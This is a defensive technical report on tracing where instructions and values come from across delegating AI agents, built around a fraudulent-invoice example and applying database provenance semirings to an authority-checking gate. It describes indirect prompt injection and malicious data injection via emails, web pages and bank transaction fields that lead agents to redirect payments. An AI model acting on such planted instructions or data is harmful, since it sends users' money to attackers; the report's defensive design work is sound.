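# Tracking where instructions came from across chains of delegating AI agents

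## Why an agent needs to know where an instruction came from

Provenance is a record of which inputs an item came from and how a system combined them. In systems of AI agents, the items are the messages, summaries and values that agents pass to one another, and the inputs are things like a user's request, an email or a web page. These inputs differ in authority, which is the right to determine a consequential action such as a bank transfer. For example, a user has the right to tell an assistant how to spend the user's money, but someone who writes a web page does not. When several agents share a task, the one that finally acts often cannot tell whether an instruction came from the user or from a web page.

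### Agents, tools and a single stream of text

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An agent wraps such a model in ordinary software. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists an agent's usual parts as one or more models, a memory, and tools, which are functions for looking things up or changing something in the outside world.

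A model acts on the outside world only through software. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software shows the model a list of tools, the model writes a structured request (a tool call), and the host program carries it out. The result then joins the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the results of earlier tool calls in the context, which is all the text the model works from at that moment. The paper cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions rather than only look things up.

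Agents also delegate to other agents. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes how a lead agent in the coding product Claude Code can give parts of a job to teammates that work in parallel. An agent that receives its task from another agent is a subagent, and a handoff occurs each time one agent passes a task, result or message to another. A subagent often gets only a partial description of what the user wanted, because the agent above it left out the rest when summarising.

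All of this text reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with how databases work. A well-built website sends the database its command separately from the visitor's input, so the database can never run the input as a command. A language model has no such separation and only predicts the next token from the text it has received.

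Developers use role tags to mark where each part of the sequence came from, such as the user or a tool. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how much these tags matter inside the model. The researchers trained small classifiers on the model's internal activations for identical web text in different tags, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran a conversation through gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, and found that the model identified the source of a text by its style. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as "reasoning" under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was wrapped in user tags.

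### The invoice

Suppose someone asks an office assistant to pay this month's invoice from the print shop. The coordinating agent asks an email subagent to find the invoice and report what the company owes. The email subagent finds a message, apparently from the print shop, with the invoice attached and a line about a change of bank, followed by a new account number. It reports that €4,000 is due on Friday, payable to the new account. The coordinating agent turns this report into an order to a payment subagent, which sends the money using the bank's transfer tool.

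The company's supplier records still list the old account. The print shop may have changed banks, or a fraudster may have written the email. The payment subagent can't easily tell which, because it receives the account number in an ordinary instruction from the coordinating agent, in the same sentence as the amount, so the number looks like something the user asked for.

Criminals have long used this trick on people. It is a form of business email compromise, which Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox* explains as taking over or imitating a supplier's or executive's email account to redirect payments. Small businesses make good targets because they tend to approve account changes without checking them through another channel. An agent that follows any payment instruction it finds in the inbox has the same weakness and works faster than a person.

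### Instructions hidden in data

The email could also address the agent directly and tell any assistant that reads it to pay at once and skip the usual checks. This is called indirect prompt injection. An attacker with no access to the system plants text where the system will later retrieve it, and the model treats the text as an instruction. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and other systems. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed the attacker was the user. The paper already listed emails to personal assistants as one way to deliver the attack.

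Such attacks have since appeared outside the laboratory. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in October that the company Barracuda had found similar text in phishing emails. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes the closest match to the invoice story, a campaign of fake invoices for around $88,000 that the firm Sublime Security observed on October 22. Most were addressed to financial controllers. To a person, the emails looked like ordinary invoice fraud, with a discount about to expire, but an agent reading them also received a hidden instruction.

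An agent needs to know where values came from as much as where instructions came from. Kim and colleagues distinguish indirect prompt injection from what they call malicious data injection, where the attacker supplies no instruction, only a false value that a sensitive operation then uses. Their examples include financial details. The print shop email in its plain form is malicious data injection. It contains an account number and a polite explanation, so a filter that looks for suspicious commands would find nothing to remove.

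### The confused deputy

Computer security calls a program in the payment subagent's position a confused deputy. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler (a program that translates source code) kept usage statistics in its home directory, so the operating system gave it permission to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records with debugging output.

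No single part of the system was broken. Hardy concluded that the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources", its own permissions and the user's, and had no way to specify which to use for each file. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but some applications needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both name a file and carry permission to write to it. A user with no right to the billing file has no such reference to give the compiler, and cannot make the compiler use its own.

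The payment subagent is a deputy of this kind. It holds the company's bank credentials, and it takes the account number from a stranger. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the problem as "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Surapani and colleagues describe a case much like the invoice case. A user asks only for a summary of the invoices in an inbox, but text in one message requests a payment. The coordinating agent passes the request to a finance subagent without passing on the read-only limit, and the bank receives a valid credential and pays.

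Agents are harder to protect than Hardy's compiler, which was fixed code and received the file name as a separate argument. An agent's choice depends on everything in its context and may vary from run to run, and the harmful request is embedded in other text. Other agents also do little to stop such a request. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that developers generally do not train models to question the authority behind a prompt, so an agent that receives the request from upstream treats it as authorized.

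David C concludes that language models are "inherently confusable" and that programmers can repair a classical confused deputy but can only limit the damage from a confused model. That seems right about the model alone, but ordinary code around it can still refuse a transfer if that code can find out where the account number came from.

### Sender, origin and authorisation

Whether the payment order was genuine depends on three things: who sent the message, where its content originated, and who authorised the action. In a conversation between two people, these are usually the same person, but in the invoice case they diverge a little more at each handoff.

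| Item | Who sent it | Where its content originated | What the user authorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request | The user | The user | Paying the print shop's invoice |
| The email | Someone using the print shop's name | The email's author | Reading it to find the invoice |
| The summary | The email subagent | The email | Using it to learn what the company owes |
| The payment order | The coordinating agent | The user (to pay), the email (amount and account) | The payment, but no change of account |

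The payment subagent could demand a cryptographic signature on the order, and the signature would be valid, because the coordinating agent really did send it. But the signature would only show who sent the order, not where the instruction came from. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes the same gap at a digital bank. A stranger could transfer €0.02 to a customer and write instructions in the description field. When the customer later asked the bank's assistant for recent transactions, the assistant received that text from the bank's own records, a trusted source, even though anyone with two cents could have written it.

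Even a message labelled "user" may not come from the assistant's owner. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* that standard chat formats put all human input under that single role, so an assistant may mistake a bystander's words for its owner's.

Origin and authorisation are also separate. If the print shop's owner really wrote the email, its origin is known and genuine, but the owner still has no right to direct the company's money. Conversely, a user who says "pay it to whatever account they give you" has authorised a value before anyone knows what it is. A user who says "pay the invoice" surely means for the invoice to set the amount, but probably not to change the payee. People seldom spell this out. In the terms of Surapani and colleagues, such a request expresses a goal, and it leaves the system to infer limits that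 a machine could check.

One proposal is to keep two graphs and have the system check both when an agent makes a tool call. The first records who holds authority and who passed it to whom. The second records where content came from and where it can flow, and it is the only one that provenance supplies. Tallam (2026) argues in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* that even if nobody could trick an agent with planted text, a system would still have to settle whether a delegated task carries the authority of the agent that gave it, the agent that received it, or neither.

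### Integrity and the Biba rule

In the invoice case, the email subagent might reveal the company's other invoices to the fraudster. That would be a failure of confidentiality, because information would reach someone who should not have it. The fraudster's account number might also change where the payment goes. Letting information influence an action it should not influence is a failure of integrity, which is the main concern here.

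Permission to read data and permission to change it need separate rules. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force by Kenneth Biba, gives the example of a database of interstate transport routes. Many harmless programs use it, so nearly everyone should be able to read it, but military logistics depends on it in an emergency, so almost nobody should be able to change it. A single security level can't express both requirements. The report therefore gives every program and every item a separate integrity level, written il. Under its strict policy, a program s may read an item o only if il(s) ≤ il(o), and may write to it only if il(o) ≤ il(s).

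Applied to the invoice, with agents as the programs, the rules give a chain:

il(payment order) ≤ il(coordinating agent) ≤ il(summary) ≤ il(email subagent) ≤ il(email)

The payment order therefore cannot have a higher integrity level than the email. MITRE proved that, on a path of any length, the item at the end never has a higher integrity level than the item at the start. For agents, this Biba rule means that a low-integrity item does not become more trustworthy, however many trusted agents handle it. If the transfer tool accepts only orders at the user's integrity level, it will reject an order with the account number from the email.

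The trouble is that a good deal else cannot get through either. Under the strict policy a coordinating agent at the user's level may not read the summary at all. MITRE's alternative, the low-water mark policy, allows the reading and then lowers the reader to the level of what it has read:

il′(s) = min(il(s), il(o))

David C recommends much the same rule for language models, crediting an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. The rule is simple and safe, but a coordinating agent that has read one line of the summary can no longer order any payment, including the one the user asked for. MITRE found the policy's behaviour "rather disagreeable" because a program could disable itself by reading the wrong thing and would recover only after a restart.

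A single integrity level for a whole agent, or even for a whole message, is too coarse. The payment order contains an instruction from the user and an account number from the email, and labeling the order with the lower of their two levels doesn't show which part came from which source. MITRE also described a variant that blocks nothing and only records, for each item, the lowest integrity level of anything that could have influenced it. Provenance is a more detailed record of this kind.

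### What it would take for authority to follow origin

An instruction or value should carry the authority of its source, whichever agent delivers it. MITRE recognized that catching indirect sabotage requires knowing "both the ultimate source and transfer path" of information at every access. For agents, this means that software that can distinguish the user's input from the inbox's contents must label each piece of content as it enters. The system also needs a rule for labeling anything made from several inputs. Provenance semirings, an algebra from database theory, offer such a rule.

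The labels that record an instruction's source must survive the language model, which mixes its inputs freely. They must also survive handoffs between agents, where experiments have measured how often permissions and restrictions are lost. Nobody along the way should be able to forge them. Authority must be traceable too. *Delegation Without Trust* requires a cryptographic link from the authority at every hop back to a human grant, and *DelegateGuard* (2026) adds that a delegated grant may narrow the one above it but never widen it, a rule known as attenuation.

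Some part of the system must act on the labels. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns of labels that are "merely decorative", and a label the model may ignore is close to that. Surapani and colleagues would treat the model's output as a proposal and leave the decision to a gate. The gate is ordinary program code that checks authority before a tool call takes effect. In the invoice case, it would find that the user asked for the payment but that the account number came only from the email. It could then hold the transfer, compare the number with the supplier records, and ask the user about the new bank.

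## The algebra of provenance from database theory

Database researchers have had a general rule for labeling combined data since 2007, developed for a simpler version of the payment subagent's problem. A relational database stores data in tables, and a query produces a new table from one or more existing ones. A row in the new table may depend on several rows of the old ones. If someone later learns that an old row was wrong, or came from a source they don't trust, they need to know which results to throw away.

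Several research groups had already annotated database rows and worked out how a query should pass the annotations on. An annotation could be the condition under which the row exists, its number of copies, a probabilistic event, or the set of source rows that contributed to it. In *Provenance Semirings*, Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007) noticed that all four kinds of annotation required nearly the same calculation. It used one operation to combine the annotations of rows that a query merged and another for rows that it joined. Only the meaning of the two operations differed, so they defined the calculation once, for annotations of any kind.

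### Annotated relations

A K-relation is a function R that gives every possible row t an annotation R(t) from a set K, such as true and false, the natural numbers, or a list of trust levels. The annotation 0 means the row is not in the table, and only finitely many rows may have a nonzero annotation. If K contains just true and false, R is an ordinary table. If K is the natural numbers, R(t) is the number of copies of t.

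K also needs an element 1, which means that a row is simply present, and two operations. Addition (+) records alternative use, where any one of the inputs is enough for the result. Multiplication (·) records joint use, where the result needs all of them. Each database operation then has a fixed effect on annotations:

| Operation | What it does to rows | Annotation of a result row t |
|---|---|---|
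| Union | Pools the rows of two tables | R₁(t) + R₂(t) |
| Projection | Drops columns and merges rows that become identical | The sum of R(t′) over all rows t′ that merge into t |
| Join | Pairs rows that agree on their shared columns | R₁(t₁) · R₂(t₂) |
| Selection | Keeps the rows that pass a test P | R(t) · P(t), where P(t) is 1 or 0 |
| Renaming | Renames columns | Unchanged |

Suppose the company in the invoice case stored this information in tables. A table of payment requests has a row for the print shop, labeled with the provenance token u for the user's message. A table of bank accounts has two rows for the shop, one with the new account from the email (token e) and one with the old account from the supplier records (token v). Joining the two tables gives two possible payments. The payment to the new account is labeled u·e, and the payment to the old account is labeled u·v.

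Now suppose the email had been honest and repeated the old account number. The union would merge the two identical account rows and label the result e + v, and the join would give

u·(e + v) = u·e + u·v

This payment needs the user's request and either of the other two sources. If the company stops trusting the email, it can set e to 0. This leaves u·v, so the payment is still fully supported. In the fraudulent case, setting e to 0 leaves nothing to support the new account.

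### Why the laws are those of a semiring

That last equation used the distributive law of school algebra. It holds here because Green and colleagues require K to be a commutative semiring, which means that for all annotations a, b and c:

- a + b = b + a, (a + b) + c = a + (b + c), and a + 0 = a
- a·b = b·a, (a·b)·c = a·(b·c), and a·1 = a
- a·(b + c) = a·b + a·c
- a·0 = 0

Subtraction and division are missing, since nothing in the table of operations calls for them.

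These laws are needed to keep a row's annotation the same when a database rewrites a query. A database seldom runs a query exactly as written. An optimizer first turns it into a faster form that gives the same rows, using identities that programmers have relied on for decades. For example, pooling two tables and joining the result to a third gives the same rows as joining each to the third and then pooling. The first plan gives a row the annotation (a + b)·c and the second gives it a·c + b·c. If these differed, the row's annotation would depend on which plan the optimizer chose.

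According to Proposition 3.4 of the paper, a standard list of such identities holds for K-relations if and only if K is a commutative semiring. The "only if" half is easy to see with three tables that each contain the same single row, annotated a, b and c respectively. For these tables, the identity about pooling and joining is the distributive law. The other identities give the other laws in the same way.

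The list omits two identities that hold for ordinary tables: pooling a table with itself leaves it unchanged, and so does joining it with itself. Including them would require a + a = a and a·a = a. Green and colleagues also wanted to cover annotations that count copies, where those laws fail because pooling a table with itself doubles every count.

Equal annotations can be written in different ways. *Data Flow Control* (Summers and Wu, 2026) uses this algebra to set rules for database queries that AI agents write. In its example, an optimizer may turn t₁·s₁ + t₁·s₂ into t₁·(s₁ + s₂). The first expression mentions tokens four times and the second three times, so a rule that counted mentions could give different results for the same query. The paper's system avoids this by defining its rules over the fully expanded form, as a list of products.

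### Two rows with the same lineage

The simplest provenance record is a flat lineage, the set of all input rows that contributed to a result. Green and colleagues show what it misses with a table R of three rows, each with its own token:

| A | B | C | Token |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | c | p |
| d | b | e | r |
| f | g | e | s |

Their query produces pairs of an A value and a C value:

q(R) = π_AC(π_AB R ⋈ π_BC R ∪ π_AC R ⋈ π_BC R)

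π keeps only the named columns and ⋈ is a join. The first half takes an A value from one row and a C value from any row with the same B value. The second half takes both values from one row, once for every row with the same C value. A row always matches itself, so a token can appear twice in one product.

Consider the output row (d, e). In the first half, only row r has d in column A, and only row r has both the same B value and e in column C. This gives r·r. In the second half, row r supplies the pair, and two rows, r and s, have e in column C. This gives r·r + r·s. The total is 2r² + rs. The same steps for (f, e) give s·s + s·s + s·r, or 2s² + rs. The full output is:

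| Output row | Flat lineage | Polynomial | With r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, c) | {p} | 2p² | 2p² |
| (a, e) | {p, r} | pr | 0 |
| (d, c) | {p, r} | pr | 0 |
| (d, e) | {r, s} | 2r² + rs | 0 |
| (f, e) | {r, s} | 2s² + rs | 2s² |

A derivation is a way to obtain the row, and each product in a polynomial represents one kind of derivation. The polynomial 2s² + rs means that the query can produce (f, e) in three ways. Two use s twice, and one uses r and s once each.

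If r turns out to be untrustworthy, (d, e) has to be discarded because every derivation of it needs r, but (f, e) can stay because s alone is enough to derive it. The flat lineage is {r, s} for both rows, so someone who had only the lineage would have to keep both or discard both. A single integrity level has the same problem. MITRE's approach, which records the lowest level of anything that could have influenced an item, would give both rows the level of r, even though (f, e) doesn't need r.

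### Computing once and evaluating later

The annotations in this example come from ℕ[X], the semiring of polynomials with natural-number coefficients whose variables are the tokens in a set X. To evaluate a polynomial, one replaces each token with a value, such as a trust level, from another semiring K and applies K's own + and ·.

By Proposition 4.2, for every commutative semiring K and every assignment v of values in K to the tokens, exactly one homomorphism Eval_v from ℕ[X] to K sends each token x to v(x). Mathematicians call this property universality. A homomorphism is a function that sends 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, and applying it to a sum or a product gives the same value as applying it to each part first and then adding or multiplying.

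The practical result is Theorem 4.3. Let R be a table with annotations from K, and let R̄ be the same table with a separate token on each row. Then for every query q built from the operations above,

q(R) = Eval_v(q(R̄))

The left side runs the query on the real annotations, while the right side runs it on bare tokens and fills in the values afterwards. They agree because applying a homomorphism before or after a query gives the same result (the paper's Proposition 3.5). As a check, suppose R contains 2 copies of row p, 5 of row r and 1 of row s. Counting copies of (d, e) directly gives 5·5 + 5·5 + 5·1 = 55, and putting r = 5 and s = 1 into 2r² + rs also gives 55.

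A system can therefore record provenance before anyone decides whom to trust. If the company learns on Thursday that a criminal has been using the print shop's mailbox since Monday, it can set the tokens of that week's emails to 0 and re-evaluate the recorded provenance without rerunning anything.

*The Semiring Framework for Database Provenance* (Tannen, 2017) evaluates one small example in several ways. Two zoologists, Sue and Val, keep notes. Sue records that cats eat mice (token p) and rats (q). Val records that there are gray mice (r), red mice (s) and gray rats (t). Their colleague Zack joins their notes to list the colors of what cats eat. The entry for gray has the polynomial pr + qt, and the entry for red has ps.

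For access control, the values are clearance levels, in the order Pub < Conf < Sec < TSec, for public, confidential, secret and top secret. Someone who needs two items jointly must have clearance for the more secret one, so · is the maximum. Someone who can use either of two items needs clearance only for the less secret one, so + is the minimum. The element 1 is Pub, and 0 is an extra level above TSec that nobody holds. Suppose that both of Sue's notes are public, Val's notes on mice are top secret, and Val's note on rats is confidential. Then

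pr + qt = min(max(Pub, TSec), max(Pub, Conf)) = min(TSec, Conf) = Conf

ps = max(Pub, TSec) = TSec

A reader with confidential clearance may therefore learn that cats eat something gray. One of the two derivations uses a top secret note, but the reader could reach the same conclusion through the other, which relies only on the rats.

The same two polynomials also give trust, confidence and price:

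| Reading | + | · | Values of p, q, r, s, t | Gray: pr + qt | Red: ps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | or | and | yes, yes, no, no, yes | yes | no |
| Clearance | minimum | maximum | Pub, Pub, TSec, TSec, Conf | Conf | TSec |
| Confidence | maximum | multiply | 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| Price | minimum | add | $10, $10, $6, $1, $8 | $16 | $11 |

The best derivation can differ between readings. The highest confidence for gray comes from the rats (0.9 × 0.8), while the lowest price comes from the mice ($10 + $6). A system that kept only the best derivation under one of these readings could not give the right answer under the other.

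*On the Impact of Provenance Semiring Theory* (Senellart, 2024) describes ProvSQL, an extension of the PostgreSQL database that works this way. ProvSQL gives every row a random identifier as its token and rewrites each query so that the database computes a label alongside the answer. To get clearances or counts, the user then supplies a table of values for the tokens. In one example, a query checks whether an intelligence agency has two employees in the same city. Most of the pairs that would prove it include someone whose record is confidential or higher, but New York has a director whose record is unclassified and a janitor whose record is restricted, so the answer "yes" is only restricted.

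### What each simplification loses

Full polynomials hold more than most uses need, and there are several standard ways to simplify them. Green (2011), in *Containment of Conjunctive Queries on Annotated Relations*, arranges these in a hierarchy and applies each to the table R above:

| Kind of label | (d, e) | (f, e) | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials, ℕ[X] | 2r² + rs | 2s² + rs | Nothing |
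| Boolean polynomials, 𝔹[X] | r² + rs | s² + rs | How many derivations use the same tokens in the same way |
| Trio(X), named after a database project | 2r + rs | 2s + rs | How often a derivation uses each token |
| Why-provenance, Why(X) | {{r}, {r, s}} | {{s}, {r, s}} | Both of the above |
| Positive Boolean expressions, PosBool(X) | r | s | Also any derivation that needs more than another one does |
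| Flat lineage, Lin(X) | {r, s} | {r, s} | Also which tokens belong together |

Every simplification here is a homomorphism, so a system can simplify labels before or after a query and get the same result. Dropping coefficients from ℕ[X] gives 𝔹[X], and dropping exponents gives Trio(X). Dropping both gives why-provenance, a set of sets in which each inner set is enough to produce the row. Why-provenance can be simplified further in two ways. PosBool(X) keeps only the minimal sets, while flat lineage merges all the sets into one, and neither result can be recovered from the other.

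PosBool(X) follows the absorption law, a + a·b = a, which makes sense for trust. If a is trustworthy, so is the result, whatever b is, and if a is not trustworthy, a·b isn't either. The law also holds for ordered clearance levels, so PosBool(X) keeps all the information needed to determine trust or clearance.

The simplified label is too coarse for confidence and price, where using an item twice can matter. If r has confidence 0.9 and s has confidence 0.5, the polynomial 2r² + rs gives max(0.81, 0.45) = 0.81, but the simplified label r gives 0.9. *Provenance Analysis for Logic and Games* (Grädel and Tannen, 2019) describes absorptive polynomials, which keep exponents but drop any product that contains another. Tannen's example simplifies x²y + xy + y² + xz to xy + y² + xz, because anyone who can supply x²y can also supply xy.

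Another weakness of flat lineage is that it includes rows a query reads unnecessarily, which matters for agents that read more than they need. Green compares a query that returns the rows (x, y) of a table with one that returns the same rows on condition that the table contains some row that starts with x. Every row meets this condition by itself, so the two queries always return the same rows. But the second query's lineage also includes every other row that starts with x. Under PosBool(X) the extra check makes no difference. If the row's own token is a and another row that starts with x has the token b, the label is a·(a + b) = a² + ab, which simplifies to a. More generally, two queries of this kind that always return the same rows always give the same PosBool(X) labels.

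PosBool(X) therefore seems the natural choice for a gate that decides whether trusted sources are enough to support a payment. An investigator might want more detail, because the PosBool(X) label of (d, e) is r, which doesn't show that s was also involved.

### ORCHESTRA and its trust conditions

Green and colleagues said in a June 2007 talk that ORCHESTRA, a system in which separate databases share data directly with one another, motivated the algebra. They wanted to express trust conditions in terms of provenance. *Update Exchange with Mappings and Provenance* (Green, Karvounarakis and colleagues, 2007) describes the system they built at the University of Pennsylvania.

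ORCHESTRA was for biologists, whose databases often contradict one another and who have no agreed authority to decide which is right. Each participant, or peer, keeps and edits its own database in its own format. Administrators write mappings, which are logical rules for translating one peer's data into another's format. Each peer periodically imports what the others have published and uses its trust conditions to decide which rows to accept.

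The paper's example has three peers that hold names of organisms. They are GUS, BioSQL and uBio, and uBio specializes in synonyms. Numbers stand in for names. BioSQL can obtain the row "organism 3 has the name 2" in two ways. GUS has a row that says so (token p₃), which the mapping m₁ copies across. Alternatively, BioSQL's own data calls organism 3 by the name 5 (p₁), uBio lists 2 as a synonym of 5 (p₂), and the mapping m₄ puts these together. The row's label is

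m₁(p₃) + m₄(p₁·p₂)

Mappings appear in the label because a peer may distrust a mapping as well as a source. To evaluate the label, ORCHESTRA multiplies the trust value of each mapping by the values of the rows it used. Suppose BioSQL trusts GUS, its own data and both mappings (T), but distrusts the row from uBio (D). Then the label evaluates to

T·T + T·T·D = T

and BioSQL accepts the row. Distrusting p₁ and p₂ together would not change this, since the copy from GUS remains. Distrusting p₂ and m₁ would break both derivations, and BioSQL would reject the row.

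A trust condition can also depend on the data itself. For example, BioSQL might refuse rows from GUS in which the name is 3 or higher, and accept rows from m₄ only if the name is 2. It then rejects two rows that it would otherwise have imported, so uBio never receives the row that would have come from them.

In ORCHESTRA, trust conditions add up along a chain of peers. A peer that imports from a neighbor gets only the rows that the neighbor accepted, then applies its own conditions to them. In the paper's words, it "delegates the ability to distrust" to the peers it imports from. A later peer therefore cannot bring back rows that an earlier one refused. This resembles the attenuation of delegated authority, except that it restricts which data a peer believes rather than what anyone may do.

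Green, Karvounarakis and colleagues explain in *Provenance in ORCHESTRA* (2010) that peers with different, even contradictory, policies can use the same provenance records, so the system doesn't have to repeat the exchange for each peer. A policy can also assign scores instead of yes or no, and if two sources conflict, the peer keeps the row with the higher score.

This system is the closest in the database literature to a chain of delegating agents. Content passes between independent parties and changes form at each step, and the final recipient judges it by its origins rather than by who delivered it. A payment subagent with a trust condition like BioSQL's could accept an account number that came from the supplier records and refuse one that came from an email, even though the coordinating agent delivered both.

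ORCHESTRA, however, had two advantages that agents lack. Its mappings were explicit rules that the administrators had written and every peer could inspect. Each peer also imported the others' original edits and recomputed all the derived rows and their provenance on its own machine, so it didn't have to rely on its neighbors' claims about where a row came from. To do the same, a payment subagent would have to rerun the email subagent and the coordinating agent, and it might not get the same order twice because language models' outputs vary from run to run.

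### A known and positive query

The theorems hold for positive queries, which are built only from the five operations in this section's first table. In such a query, adding an input row can add results but never remove any. A condition such as "pay unless the supplier is on the blocked list" is not positive, and Summers and Wu note that there is still no universally accepted way to extend the polynomials to it. Recursive queries need infinite sums, which the 2007 paper also covers.

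For agents, the harder requirement is that the query be known. A database computes a label by following the query step by step, adding at each union and multiplying at each join. When a coordinating agent reads the user's request, the email summary and the supplier records and then writes a payment order, the model performs no unions or joins that other software can observe. The software could multiply the tokens of everything in the context and label the order u·e·v. This is cautious, but it treats every input as necessary. If the email turns out to be false, a payment labeled u·e·v is no longer justified, while one labeled u·(e + v) is still justified by the user's request and the supplier records. Proposition 3.4 does not apply either, because it derives the laws from identities between queries, and prompts have no comparable list of identities. For instance, swapping the order of two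 documents may change what a model writes.

The theorems do apply when an agent writes a query and a database runs it. In Summers and Wu's example, a tax assistant copies a user's receipts into a table of business expenses. The database can require that every expense derive from a real receipt and that the assistant deduct no more than half the cost of a meal. It enforces these rules on any positive query the assistant writes, regardless of why the assistant wrote it.

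But the label covers only the rows that the query used. If an email persuaded the assistant to run the query, the email's token appears nowhere in the result. Summers and Wu leave policies over an agent's whole sequence of actions to future work, though their system can already keep untrusted rows out of results that will go into a prompt. ORCHESTRA's labels suggest a partial remedy. They name the mapping as well as the data, so a label could likewise include a token for whoever or whatever caused the agent to write the query. But someone would have to identify that cause, and the information needed to do so is inside the language model.

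## Turning provenance into authority

A provenance polynomial records which inputs a payment order used, but not whether the company should act on the order. Deciding that requires evaluating the polynomial with values that represent authority, as database researchers have done for trust, clearance and price. The method below for applying this to an agent's authority is this report's own, though it uses only standard parts.

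### Four levels

Let there be four levels of authority, in the order

None < Outside < Tool < User

"User" is for what the user wrote. "Tool" is for records the company controls and reaches through its tools, such as the supplier records. "Outside" is for content anyone could have written, such as an email or a web page. "None" is for content that is missing or no longer trusted by the company at all.

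The level depends on who wrote the content, not on how it arrived. The transaction descriptions at Bunq, for example, are Outside even though they came from the bank's own records.

If an order needs two inputs jointly, an attacker who controls either one can corrupt it, so the order gets the lower of their levels. If either input is enough, the order is as good as the better one, so it gets the higher level:

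a · b = min(a, b)

a + b = max(a, b)

The element 0 is None and the element 1 is User. The semiring laws hold:

- The order and grouping of the inputs make no difference to a minimum or a maximum.
- max(a, None) = a and min(a, User) = a, so 0 and 1 are neutral as required.
- min(a, None) = None.
- min(a, max(b, c)) = max(min(a, b), min(a, c)). To see this, suppose b is at least as high as c. Then the left side is min(a, b). On the right, min(a, b) is at least as high as min(a, c), so the right side is min(a, b) too. If c is higher, swap the names.

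The four levels therefore form a commutative semiring, so software can record polynomials first and fill in the levels later. Tannen lists the same structure, with the numbers from 0 to 1 in place of levels, as the "fuzzy logic" semiring. The absorption law, max(a, min(a, b)) = a, also holds, so PosBool(X) labels are enough here, as they were for clearance.

### The invoice

As before, u is the token for the user's request, e for the email and v for the supplier records. We set u = User, e = Outside and v = Tool.

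| Where the account number appears | Label | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the email | u·e | min(User, Outside) = Outside |
| Only in the supplier records | u·v | min(User, Tool) = Tool |
| In both, independently | u·e + u·v | max(Outside, Tool) = Tool |
| Only in the email, after the company stops trusting it (e = None) | u·e | min(User, None) = None |

A gate that accepts accounts at Tool or above would hold the payment to the fraudster's account and allow a payment to the old account.

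The second source must be independent of the first. Suppose a clerk, with token k, copied the new number from the email into the supplier records last week. If the records keep provenance, the entry has the label k·e instead of v, and the payment has the label u·e + u·k·e. Absorption reduces this to u·e, which is still Outside. If the records don't keep provenance, the entry gets the token v and the payment goes through. An attacker who can fake a second source can get a payment through in the same way.

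The level also doesn't show whether anyone asked for the payment. Both u·v and v evaluate to Tool, so if an agent read the supplier records and decided by itself to pay the print shop, its order would have the same level as one the user requested. The gate can catch this by evaluating the label again with u = None. The label u·v then drops to None, while v stays at Tool. An order that keeps its level in this test does not depend on the user's request, and the gate should refuse it.

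A single threshold for the whole order won't work either. The instruction to pay needs the level User, because only the user can decide to pay, while the account needs the level Tool. The amount has only the level Outside because it comes from the invoice attached to the email, but this is acceptable because the user meant the invoice to set it. The gate therefore needs a separate label for each argument of the tool call. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) records provenance this way, using a graph of an agent's run with an edge from each source to the argument it supplied.

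Another option is to replace the ranking with sets of permissions. Let u = {pay, amount, account}, v = {account} and e = {amount}, with intersection for joint use and union for alternative use. This is also a commutative semiring. The account number in the email gets u·e = {amount}, which does not include the right to set the account, while the one in the supplier records gets u·v = {account}, which does. Labeling the whole order as one item would give u·e·v, the empty set, so here too each argument needs its own label.

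*Bounded Agents* (2026) combines delegated permissions in a similar way. A scope lists the resources, types of action and classes of data that an agent may use, plus combinations of actions that it may not perform. When one agent delegates to another, the system keeps only the items that both scopes permit and all the prohibitions from either. Restrictions can therefore only accumulate, which is attenuation. Each delegation corresponds to a multiplication in the algebra.

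### Copies of the same email

Suppose the email subagent mentions the fraudster's email in three separate reports. The account number now has the label

u·e + u·e + u·e

Its level is max(Outside, Outside, Outside) = Outside, so the copies don't raise it. The same is true if the fraudster sends three different emails, each with its own token.

In the counting semiring, where + is ordinary addition, setting every token to 1 gives 3. A rule such as "accept an account that at least two messages confirm" would then approve the payment. Repetition takes an attacker almost no effort, and agents that summarize one another's work produce it by accident.

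*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to evidence. Its method traces every report back to the original observations behind it and takes the union of these sets, so each observation counts once however many reports repeat it. Suppose a source has been right eight times and wrong twice, and two answers start out equally likely. Under the paper's formula, one report from this source makes the answer it supports 75% likely, and two relayed copies of that report don't change the figure. Mistaking the copies for two new observations from the same source would raise it to 94%.

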